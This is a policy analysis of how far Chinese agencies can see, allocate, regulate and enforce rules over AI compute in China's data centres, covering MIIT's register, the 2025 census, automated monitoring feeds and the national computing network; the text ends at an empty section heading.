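# Chinese state capacity to oversee domestic AI compute

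## What does it take to oversee AI compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the chips that supply it. The most advanced AI chips have come from American designers and a Taiwanese manufacturer, and since 2022 the United States has used China's dependence on them to limit what Chinese AI companies can buy. China is now building its own supply. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will lose their main leverage over Chinese AI, and only the Chinese government will be in a position to oversee the chips inside China. How much it could oversee depends on registers, networks, licences and agencies that it has built largely for other purposes.

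### Chips, clusters and two kinds of number

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is a Chinese counterpart. One chip does little alone, so developers use fast connections to join thousands of them into a cluster that can work on a single task. Data centres house these clusters and supply them with electricity and cooling.

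Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes enormous quantities of data. Running the finished model is called inference. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a model may produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the standard case for governing AI through its hardware, cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. The distinction matters for oversight because training a leading model happens at a few very large sites, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on much more modest equipment.

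Rules about compute rely on two measures that are easy to confuse. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is hardware speed, measured in operations per second. China's official compute figures use this second measure and are given in EFLOPS, a unit equal to 10^18 operations per second.

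US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used both. Developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and owners had to report any cluster with fast internal networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster at that speed would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Real clusters never run at full speed without interruption, so in practice the run would take some weeks.

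Because speed is a property of a building and training compute is a property of a model, a government with a perfect list of buildings and their speeds would know how quickly somebody could carry out a very large training run, but not whether anybody was doing so. The same cluster can also be used to answer chatbot queries. Two speed totals in EFLOPS are comparable only at the same numerical precision, because a chip performs more operations per second when it works with less precise numbers.

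### Why compute is a handle

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people), mostly for physical reasons. A large cluster is hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even without networking, storage or cooling. A cluster's owner can cut off a user's access, but nobody can withdraw a published algorithm once people have copied it. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed.

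Few companies make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design. Belfield, who models his proposals on the control of nuclear technology, finds that the AI chip supply chain depends on fewer manufacturers than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have one to three, while each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

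Most of this would still be true if China made its own chips. A Huawei chip draws power, sits in a building and has a rated speed, just as an Nvidia chip does, and its owner can unplug it. But China's supply would no longer be concentrated in the United States and its allies. It might instead become concentrated in a handful of Chinese firms that take the place of TSMC and Nvidia.

Overseeing AI through compute has weak points in any country, and they would affect China as much as the EU or the United States. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, and some specialised models could be dangerous at a small scale. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the legal limit. Belfield concedes that his own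 proposals would lose much of their appeal if developers learned to spread frontier training over many separate sites.

### Four abilities

Sastry and colleagues name three capacities that compute can strengthen: visibility into who is developing AI, allocation of the means to develop it, and enforcement of the rules. They compare these to state capacity, political scientists' term for a state's practical ability to carry out its decisions. For a single state overseeing the chips on its own soil, it helps to separate making rules from enforcing them, since many countries have strict rules that nobody checks. That gives four abilities: visibility, allocation, rule-making, and enforcement.

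A state has to know where its compute is, who controls it and, ideally, what it is being used for. Location is the easiest of these to establish. Ansari graded 20 technical mechanisms by readiness and rated cloud companies' billing records and coarse electricity monitoring as usable today. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads by their power and network patterns has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators were not trying to fool it. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, which would count operations directly, are still being researched.

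To oversee AI compute, a state has to be able to decide who gets it, or at least influence who does. It could do this gently, through subsidies, publicly owned data centres and planning decisions, or more forcefully, by taking capacity from one user and giving it to another.

A state must be able to set conditions on the use of AI compute. It usually does this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or cluster capacity above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Belfield outlines stricter options, the strictest of which would require developers to get a regulator's approval before starting a large training run, as companies already do before launching a rocket.

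The state also has to enforce those conditions, which requires detecting violations as well as punishing them. Even the pioneering European, American and British arrangements were weak at detection because, as Ansari points out, they all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. For punishment, Belfield prefers to stop developers that refuse oversight from accumulating chips.

A government can have these abilities without wanting to use them for safety, which in this debate means preventing severe harm, such as AI assistance with biological weapons or systems that slip out of human control. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order and its reporting duties, although American officials were no less capable than before. China's internet regulator softened its planned rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023, probably to help domestic developers, according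 to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. A register of data centres can help officials find spare capacity or favour particular firms without making anyone safer. Sastry and colleagues warn that oppressive governments could abuse such tools.

### The leverage that Chinese chips would weaken

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the chips most relevant to AI, along with advanced equipment for making them. Chinese companies responded in part by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. These supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst interviewed in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). On 16 November 2026 Washington moved to restrict these rentals too. Foreign data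 centres now need an American licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power, and they must identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Within days Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its plans for new data centres.

Washington's leverage is its ability to withhold chips. Ansari notes that the export controls themselves provide no way to verify what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, and they were never a system for supervising how Chinese developers train their models. Belfield proposes something closer to supervision, in which countries could import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI at home and let an international agency certify that they did, though a country with another supplier could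 refuse those terms.

Chinese chipmakers would be the other supplier. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. But CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips would reach half the market in 2026. The Chinese government has also begun rejecting American chips. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because, Brookings explains, Beijing objected.

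Analysts disagree about whether the controls caused this. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) traces China's state funding for chips to 2014, years before the controls, while Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation. The cause matters less for oversight than whether the trend will continue. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* predicts that Beijing will keep backing its chip industry even if Washington relaxes the controls for a while.

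### Lost, or in other hands?

One view of what happens next is that governance is lost. International proposals need something to offer or withhold, and Belfield makes access to advanced chips a key incentive in all four institutions he designs. Ansari treats the present concentration of chipmaking as a temporary opportunity. Meters and locks inside chips would take up to four years to develop and about four more to spread widely, and by then the few countries that now dominate chipmaking may no longer do so. Beijing would still have power over Chinese compute, but on this view that is little comfort. A government that sees AI as a contest with the United States has reasons not to restrain its own companies, and if it claimed to be restraining them, outsiders would struggle to check.

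The rival answer is that governance passes to the Chinese state. The chips remain as visible and countable as before, and the state has unusual means of control over its territory. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that central rules override local ones, the national plan binds government bodies across the country, and the state holds stakes in many important companies. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, argues that no globally acceptable set of guardrails was ever possible without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American controls have blocked progress towards one. If that is right, the leverage the United States is now losing was always a poor substitute for Beijing's participation.

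These positions partly rest on different meanings of governance. People who fear a loss usually mean an assurance that other countries can rely on, while people who expect a transfer mean that somebody is able to exercise control. Both could be right if Beijing firmly controls Chinese compute and no one else has a say in it. The two groups really disagree about whether Chinese agencies have the abilities that the second group credits them with, and whether they would use those abilities in ways that foreigners could see.

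### Who holds which power

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies with overlapping responsibilities.

| Body | Main power over compute |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; launched the project for a national computing network in 2021 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Regulates industry and telecoms, including the licensing of data centre businesses |
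| National Data Administration (NDA) | Leads work on the national computing network |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet; receives the filings that providers make for algorithms and generative AI services |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Administers export controls; its draft rule of October 2026 contains a compute threshold |
| State telecom carriers | Build and run data centres and the lines between them |
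| Local governments | Carry out central policy; sponsor and host data centres |

The national computing network is a plan to link data centres across China so that the state can monitor, share and schedule their capacity. MERICS describes it as a way to get more out of scarce chips, both Chinese and stockpiled American ones. Beijing launched a companion programme, East Data West Computing, in February 2022 to move data processing from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and power. Neither project began as a safety measure.

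Unlike the ministries, China Telecom and the other carriers are companies, and the state steers them as an owner through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). Jernite and colleagues stress that SASAC uses the tools of a shareholder rather than those of a regulator. This gives the central government a direct way to oversee the carriers' data centres, but no comparable way to oversee those of Alibaba or Tencent.

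Central control looks weakest over local governments. They have little legal freedom, since any local regulation that contradicts a national one is invalid. Yet by March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning computing centres for AI. Liu Liehong, head of the then newly created NDA, urged local authorities in an article in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* to stop "blind and disorderly" construction. His public appeal suggests that he did not fully control what was built.

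## What does the Chinese state know about its compute?

Chinese officials learn about data centres mostly by asking the companies that run them. MIIT keeps a register of computing centres, and in 2025 it joined two other agencies in a one-off national census. Since January 2026 it has been replacing forms with automatic data feeds. Officials have now collected fairly detailed information about the machines, but far less about what the machines compute.

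### The register

Companies register their sites on MIIT's China Computing Platform, a national website where customers can also rent capacity. For the 2024 update, MIIT required them to list every computing centre of more than 100 standard racks individually and to update its figures. Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) passed on the order in January 2025 in *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) and gave local companies a week to comply.

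A standard rack represents 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply that each H100 needs at least 1.25 kilowatts, and networking and storage might raise that to about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 250 kilowatts would run roughly 180 chips, or 22 servers with eight chips each.

MIIT's registration threshold is low. The American order of 2023 applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s, more than 500 times that threshold. No single site capable of training a leading model could lawfully stay off MIIT's register. A developer who wanted to hide 10,000 chips by keeping each site below the threshold would have to spread them over more than 50 rooms and find a way to train across all of them.

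Racks are a poor unit for counting AI chips because they measure electrical capacity. A hall full of a bank's record-keeping servers can have the same rack count as a cluster of Ascend chips, so officials had to ask for more information to find the AI chips.

### The census of March 2025

The NDRC, MIIT and NDA ordered a national count of compute as it stood at midnight on 31 March 2025. Shanghai's notice, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), went out on 17 April and set a deadline of 22 April. Companies had to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

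The census covered general-purpose and AI computing at sites that companies had built, were building or were planning. For each site, Shanghai asked for the investment, computing capacity, number of standard racks, share of racks with equipment installed, energy efficiency and share of green electricity. It also asked for the number of chips and the proportion that were Chinese.

The chip numbers and the domestic share matter most for oversight. Chip numbers give Beijing something like an inventory of AI capacity rather than just a list of buildings, and the domestic share shows how exposed each site is to American export controls. Information on planned sites also helps, because officials who know about a large cluster before it exists have time to set conditions on it. But the commission's list of topics did not include who used the machines or what for. The commission said the exercise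 was meant to improve planning, match supply with demand, and build the national computing network.

The agencies ran this census less than three months after companies had updated MIIT's register, which suggests that the register lacked information they needed. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, still lists unclear baseline figures and slow monitoring among the problems the industry had faced.

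### Automatic monitoring

A census goes out of date as new servers are installed, so in January 2026, after earlier pilots, MIIT ordered automated monitoring across the country. It aimed to create what its own newspaper, China Electronics News (2026), called a single national ledger of compute. Regions and "key computing companies" were to connect to the China Computing Platform in two batches, with all 31 provinces and the key companies covered by the end of 2026. MIIT also wanted checks on data quality and better analysis of the results.

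Ten provinces had connected their platforms to the national compute platform by the industry's 2025 conference, and all 31 had done so by September 2026, according to *中国算力平台实现全国一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), a dispatch from the financial news service Cailian (财联社). He Baohong, chief engineer of a research academy under MIIT, said the state could now determine how much compute the country had and monitor how it was running.

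His claim goes further than MIIT's published evidence. A province can connect its platform while many of its data centres still report nothing to it, and the announcements omit the proportion of facilities that do report. They also omit the names of the key companies and how many of them have connected. The missing company details matter because a handful of technology companies own clusters large enough for frontier training. *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), in the state-run Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, was still calling for stronger monitoring of compute that same month.

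The NDA runs its own monitoring platform, which tracked 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a summary of the agency's annual report. Two agencies thus collect overlapping data, and it is unclear how much of it they share with each other.

### What a feed can reveal

MIIT's newspaper did not list the data that companies must send, but a technical manual from the city of Xiamen shows how detailed such reporting can be. In November 2025, the city's compute scheduling platform (厦门市算力调度服务平台, 2025) set out what computing centres should report to it. For every AI card, they give the identity number, server, brand, model and rated speed. They also give each customer's name, official company number and industry.

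Every day the centres report how much compute each customer rented, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips, along with hourly readings of how heavily the customer used its chips, memory and network connections. They also report a "usage rate" for the whole centre, which is easy to misread because the manual defines it as the share of capacity rented out. A centre that has leased half its chips reports 50% even if the tenants have left them idle.

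An official could use the hourly readings and the hardware's speed to estimate training compute. Suppose a customer rents capacity rated at 10^18 operations per second, about a thousand H100s, and the readings stay near 85% for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The customer has then performed at most about 10^18 × 0.85 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Weeks of steady, heavy use with constant network traffic would also suggest training, unless somebody was disguising the work. Because company numbers are unique nationwide, officials could add up one customer's rentals in several cities, provided that the cities shared their data.

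Nothing in the manual suggests that Xiamen does any of this. Its daily data have no field for the name of a model, the type of job or the total compute of a training run. A second part of the manual covers rental contracts and includes codes for the intended application. Officials could see from these what a customer declared on signing, but they would still have to infer or ask what the customer was actually running.

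The manual also applies to only one city and predates the national order by two months. Every report must carry a fixed label that classes the capacity as "public", a further limit that recurs throughout the Chinese system.

### Identifier codes and public compute

MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, has the same limit. The plan creates a unified identifier code for compute that records each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. MIIT intends to assign codes to AI, general-purpose and supercomputing capacity, and also to the virtual machines and software interfaces through which customers often rent it. Sellers are to use the codes when they register, connect, meter and trade compute. The codes should also make it harder to count the same chips twice when several resellers offer them, though that depends on how carefully sellers apply them.

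A hierarchy of platforms, which MIIT calls nodes, handles the codes. One national node issues them. Regional nodes register resources, monitor data and help arrange the use of capacity across sites, while industry nodes gather the compute available to a single sector and connect to the regional ones, as Li (2026) explained in the newspaper Securities Daily. By September 2026 MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes. In Shanghai, a company needs registered capital of at least 50 million yuan to build an industry node, and the operator normally needs a telecoms licence. The city's notice, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2026), presents the code as how a resource enters the network and the market.

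A seller needs a code to trade through the system. A company that uses all its chips itself has nothing to sell, so the plan gives it no reason to apply for one. MIIT's targets also cover only public compute. It wanted to connect the public compute of leading companies by 2026 and nearly all public compute by 2028. The plan doesn't define "public compute", but its rules on pricing, metering and trading only make sense for capacity that outsiders can use. An AI developer's private training cluster would still have to appear in MIIT's register, with a rack count and some other basic figures, but it would not need a code, and a feed like Xiamen's would not cover it.

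It is hard to establish how much compute this leaves out. Li cites public data that put the use of public AI compute at 1.407 billion card-hours as of December 2025, but does not give the period covered. If the figure covers a full year, it equals about 160,000 chips running around the clock. The official total for AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Some of the difference will be rentable chips that stood idle, but the comparison suggests that public compute may be a small part of the total.

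### Gao Wen's seven-tenths

Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that about 70% of the work of pooling the country's computing resources was complete. He meant that roughly 70% of those resources were in a unified database "updated in real time", according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

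In the published remarks, Gao did not name the database or say whether he was counting sites, racks or computing speed. The database could be MIIT's, the NDA's or another. A machine-written news item, DoNews' *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026), interprets his remarks as meaning that 70% of AI compute is on a platform for monitoring and scheduling. That reading is plausible, but the item is weak evidence for it.

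Gao's 70% is best read as the share of the country's compute resources that are on a list. He almost certainly did not mean that the state could direct that much. The NDA counted only 110 EFLOPS as available for scheduling at the end of 2025, about 7% of the official total for AI. Gao put the coordination of computing tasks in a second stage, which would take another five years and begin with selected participants.

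Even if the database is just a list, its coverage depends on what his 70% was a share of. If he meant all compute in China, the database must include much of the compute that big technology companies keep for themselves. If he meant public compute, it could omit their private training clusters entirely. "Real time" may also be an overstatement, since Xiamen's centres send their customer readings once a day.

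The missing part is large on either reading. China's official AI capacity was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, and 30% of that is about 565 EFLOPS, or about 565,000 H100s. That would be enough for five clusters of the size the American order covered. Frontier training is so concentrated that a database could include nearly every data centre in the country and still lack the ones that matter most for safety.

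### How many chips is 2,185 EFLOPS?

The official total had risen to 2,185 EFLOPS by June 2026. The Economic Information Daily gives the precision as FP16 (16-bit arithmetic), the usual Chinese convention for AI capacity. Shenzhen, for example, set its targets for 2025 in 16-bit terms for AI, 32-bit for general-purpose computing and 64-bit for supercomputers.

An H100 performs about 10^15 such operations per second, so the total is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s (2,185 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15). China does not have that many H100s, and many of the chips in its data centres are slower. For example, a Huawei card listed as a sample entry in Xiamen's manual is rated at 280 × 10^12 operations per second, and matching the total would take 7.8 million of them. The actual number of chips depends on the mix of models in use, which Beijing has asked companies about but has not published.

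| Date | Official AI compute (EFLOPS) | Standard racks, all computing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 789, implied by the growth rate | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 13.73 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 14.45 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | – |

According to official figures, capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, doubling in the second half of 2025 and then growing by 37% in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies certainly bought a lot of chips in this period, but officials also carried out a census and connected more provinces to the monitoring platform, so some of the increase may be older machines that they had not counted before. The published totals do not separate new machines from newly counted ones.

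The total is approximate for other reasons too. It adds up the chips' rated speeds, so it does not show how many are working on a given day. Local reporting rules may also inflate it. Xiamen's manual does not specify the numerical precision for a card's speed, and it tells centres to enter the highest value where the manufacturer gives a range. On many chips, a centre could double its apparent capacity by entering the 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit one.

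The official total is hard to check independently, and electricity allows only a rough check. The 14.45 million racks of March 2026 represent about 36 gigawatts of equipment. H100s with a combined speed of 1,882 EFLOPS would need about 2.6 gigawatts, or 7% of that, and chips a third as efficient would need about 22%. The official total is therefore physically plausible, but so is a total half or twice as large.

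The reporting system covers only data centres in China, so it misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the new US restrictions push the computing done on those chips back to China, the Chinese government will be able to see more of it.

### Reasons to misreport

Nearly all these data come from companies and local governments that have an interest in what the data show. Some gain by overreporting. In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau invited compute suppliers to join the city's platforms. It promised to promote them to customers and said those that performed well might receive subsidies. In return, suppliers had to report the type and scale of their resources under 上海市数据局's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Local officials also have targets to meet, and this makes them unlikely to look hard for exaggeration. Shenzhen's plan, for example, called for 25 EFLOPS of AI compute and 500,000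 standard racks by 2025.

Other rules give operators a reason to understate their capacity. Shanghai's energy inspections for 2026 include computing facilities above 800 standard racks, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), so an operator just over that threshold could benefit from reporting slightly fewer than 800. A company that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American rules might also prefer not to enter the model and number in a government database. Overstatement is the bigger problem for planners because it adds capacity to the records that nobody can use, but a large cluster that its owner has understated or left out would be much worse for safety.

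The penalties for inaccurate reporting are vague. Shanghai made companies primarily responsible for their census figures and barred them, in principle, from changing the figures after submission. It promised to trace errors and hold people accountable, but its notice specified no fine or other sanction. The penalty is more concrete for industry nodes, where applicants who submit false material cannot apply again.

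Automating the reports prevents only some errors. Xiamen's centres must encrypt and sign their reports, so the platform can confirm who sent the data and that nobody altered them on the way. But a signature cannot prove that the centre's own software produced accurate figures. To check that, officials would need a second source, such as electricity records or a site visit. The energy inspections could supply both. China Electronics News reported in May 2026 that MIIT wants the inspections to reach all the computing companies they cover during 2026 and 2027.

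Researchers and foreign governments cannot check the national totals against site-by-site figures, because Shanghai forbade companies to leak or sell census data to anyone and threatened serious consequences for those who did. There are ordinary reasons for such a rule, including trade secrets and the risk that the United States would use a list of chips and their locations to tighten its controls.

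## Does the national computing network command private data centres?

Two programmes could give Beijing some influence over what happens inside China's data centres, but neither lets officials order Alibaba or Tencent to start, share or stop a training run. East Data West Computing influences where companies build data centres, and the national computing network is meant to send jobs to whichever site has spare capacity. The state does have influence over new sites, and its telecom carriers are starting to build very large clusters of their own.

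### Eight hubs and ten clusters

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes East Data West Computing as the fourth of China's great transfer projects, after those for water, electricity and gas. The west has cheap land, cool weather and plenty of wind and solar power. Planners designated eight regions as hubs and, within them, ten clusters for large data centres. Four hubs surround the big cities of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou–Shenzhen and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, which were to take work that does not need an instant response.

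Planners measure efficiency by dividing the electricity that enters a data centre by the electricity that reaches its computers. The Chinese average was 1.5 in 2021, so cooling and other overheads used half as much electricity as the computers themselves. The 2022 rules required a ratio below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west. An earlier plan also called for 60% of racks to hold equipment.

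In 2023 the central government added that the hubs should receive 60% of all new compute and get 80% of their energy from clean sources. It also demanded "rigid implementation". *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the policy non-profit SCSP, interprets this as a sign that builders had not fully followed the earlier plan.

### How officials steer a new site

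Officials have the most influence over a data centre before it is built. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) directed them to scrutinise new projects more closely in any area where less than half the racks were in use. The China Securities Journal reported that in 2022 western hubs began drafting entry standards for their clusters.

Shanghai's rules show how demanding such a review can be. In the 2022 selection by the city's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2022), a project needed racks with a total design power of at least 18 megawatts. It also had to generate or support 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax per kilowatt each year. For the smallest permitted project, that meant 3.6 billion yuan in revenue and 180 million in tax. Every project also had to get at least a tenth of its electricity from green sources and cover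 half its usable roof with solar panels.

District governments screened the applications first. The city counted each project's energy use when it assessed whether the district had met its energy-saving targets, so districts had a reason to reject projects that would use a lot of power. Districts also had to establish what each data centre was for. The city wanted to know about the centre's economic contribution, but officials could use the same question to find out about planned AI training before construction began.

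Local governments can also influence the price of computing. Zhongwei, the cluster in Ningxia, now rewards data centre builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment. Shanghai subsidises 10% of the rent for companies that train large models on computers in the city, according to Strider and SCSP. The subsidy works against the national programme because it pays developers to stay in the east. Eastern cities also lose tax revenue and economic output when a data centre moves away. In 2022 Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, proposed that eastern and western cities share both.

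### Do companies build where Beijing wants?

In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, Irene and Nick argue that data centres still go where it is convenient. They cite a ranking of provinces by a research academy under MIIT, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu came top and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were the only remote hubs in the top ten. They say most new capacity has gone to the outskirts of rich eastern cities.

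Their explanation is mostly about cost. The NDRC justified the programme partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the chips and the building, which dominate spending on AI. For a 400-megawatt site, a ChinaTalk colleague estimated that electricity is only about 5% of total costs over three years. Cheap power in western China therefore saves little, and a remote site may struggle to find engineers. In 2021, North, East and South China had 87.5% of the country's data centre workers.

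The official figures are very different. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI compute at the end of March 2026. If that is right, the 60% target looks comfortably met.

Both accounts can be true, because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Eight of the ten provinces in ChinaTalk's ranking lie at least partly within a hub. A company can build an hour from Shanghai, close to its customers and staff, and still count towards the national target. So the 80% figure is weak evidence that Beijing changed where companies build.

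But capacity in the west has grown quickly since that ranking. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. By September 2026 Zhongwei alone had 290, according to *10万亿级大棋局* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News report carried by the portal NetEase (网易). Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had more than 150. Together the two cities had capacity equal to about 17% of the national AI total of 2,592 EFLOPS, although their figures include some general-purpose computing. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, signed up for a new project in Zhongwei in 2026.

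AI may be helping the programme, because training a model, unlike running a chatbot, doesn't require a fast connection to users and can happen a thousand kilometres from the people who ordered it. The state broadcaster CCTV reported in October 2026 that a data centre with more than 12,000 racks was about to open in Qingyang, Gansu, for training and running large models.

Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that 34–41% of racks were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, far below the 60% goal. Officials have used land, power and permits to attract data centre construction to the west, but they have been much less able to attract customers. The national computing network is partly intended to find customers for these western data centres.

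### From cables to scheduling

The national computing network moves data and tasks to a distant machine and brings the results back (People's Daily 人民日报, 2026). Officials like to compare it to an electricity grid, which is misleading because computing power can't be sent down a cable. Moving work to a distant machine requires four things, each harder to arrange than the last.

The sites need fast links. An NDRC spokeswoman told reporters that by the end of 2025 China had built 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and that data could travel from any province to any hub in under 20 milliseconds, according to Science and Technology Daily. Rental prices have fallen too. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told the China Securities Journal that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing rented for 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, when two years earlier it might have cost over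 a million.

Buyers also need a common catalogue, which MIIT's identifier codes are meant to provide. By September 2026, the national marketplace listed more than 2,000 computing products from over 200 providers, and more than 10,000 companies had signed up to use it, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

The next step is to match jobs to capacity. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, says the match depends on how urgent the job is, which chips the job needs and what the customer can pay. At this stage the network acts as a broker. A studio in Guangdong can have its animation rendered in Guizhou, but only if the studio and the data centre both agree to the deal.

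Only the last step, scheduling across owners, would begin to resemble command. Software would send a job to one company's machines, move it to another's if they were cheaper or less busy, and divide the payment. In August 2026 the NDA announced that more than 20 scheduling operators had joined a trial platform for this, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). But Zhang told People's Daily that the industry had not yet decided whether there would be a single scheduler or how participants would share the gains.

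CGTN reported that the platform had connected 72% of China's AI compute by March 2026, and Gao Wen's "seven-tenths" probably comes from that figure. Most of the connected compute could still only be monitored, not scheduled.

The second stage of Gao's roadmap would last five years and start within single companies or between firms that already cooperate, with public access coming later. In the third stage, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where their work was being done. Gao told China Daily that this could take "one or two decades". He described the finished network as a service for customers, not as a way to take capacity from unwilling owners.

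So far, private data centres can choose whether to join the network. Shanghai's open call for suppliers binds only those that apply. Chongqing aims for 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027, and its plan invites companies to help build a shared base in Xinjiang on market terms. The NDRC says market forces will play the "decisive" role in building the network.

### Why mixed chips are hard to pool

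Chinese data centres contain more than ten kinds of AI chip, and programs written for one often do not work on another. Nvidia's chips rely on its CUDA software, while Huawei's Ascend chips need CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which draws on a Reuters report, concludes that the two systems cannot form a single seamless service. Customers might have to choose their hardware, as they do now.

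Translation software can hide some of these differences from people who only want answers from a trained model. An operator can put one copy of the model on Nvidia chips in Hebei and another on Ascend chips in Gansu, then send each question to whichever is free, because the two copies don't need to exchange data.

Training is much harder to spread across mixed chips and distant sites. The chips work on the same model and typically have to combine their results every few seconds, so a slow chip holds up the fast ones unless engineers divide the work very carefully. Distance adds further delay. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. One full exchange is 16 trillion bits, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

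Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging less data or exchanging it less often. MIIT's interconnection plan sets a goal of training across mixed clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips. Fang argues that linking scattered sites is a sensible answer to the weakness of individual Chinese chips, but he thinks the customer should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, because the customer cares most about the cost.

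Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the same newspaper that scheduling was far more complicated than outsiders imagine. Data may be in the south while free chips are in the north, and a single job may need processors at one stage and storage at another. Tencent already has to solve these problems within its own business. Solving them with its competitors as well, and revealing its workloads to them or to a state platform, would be a much bigger step.

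Pooling works best where one organisation controls the machines or the software. The Guiyang Daily reported that, according to a manager at Sugon, a supercomputer maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, use of the national supercomputing network rose from under 50% to full load after it began shifting work between centres. He is not a neutral source, because Sugon supplies much of the equipment, but such a gain is plausible for jobs that can be delayed or moved.

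### The 2 trillion yuan plan

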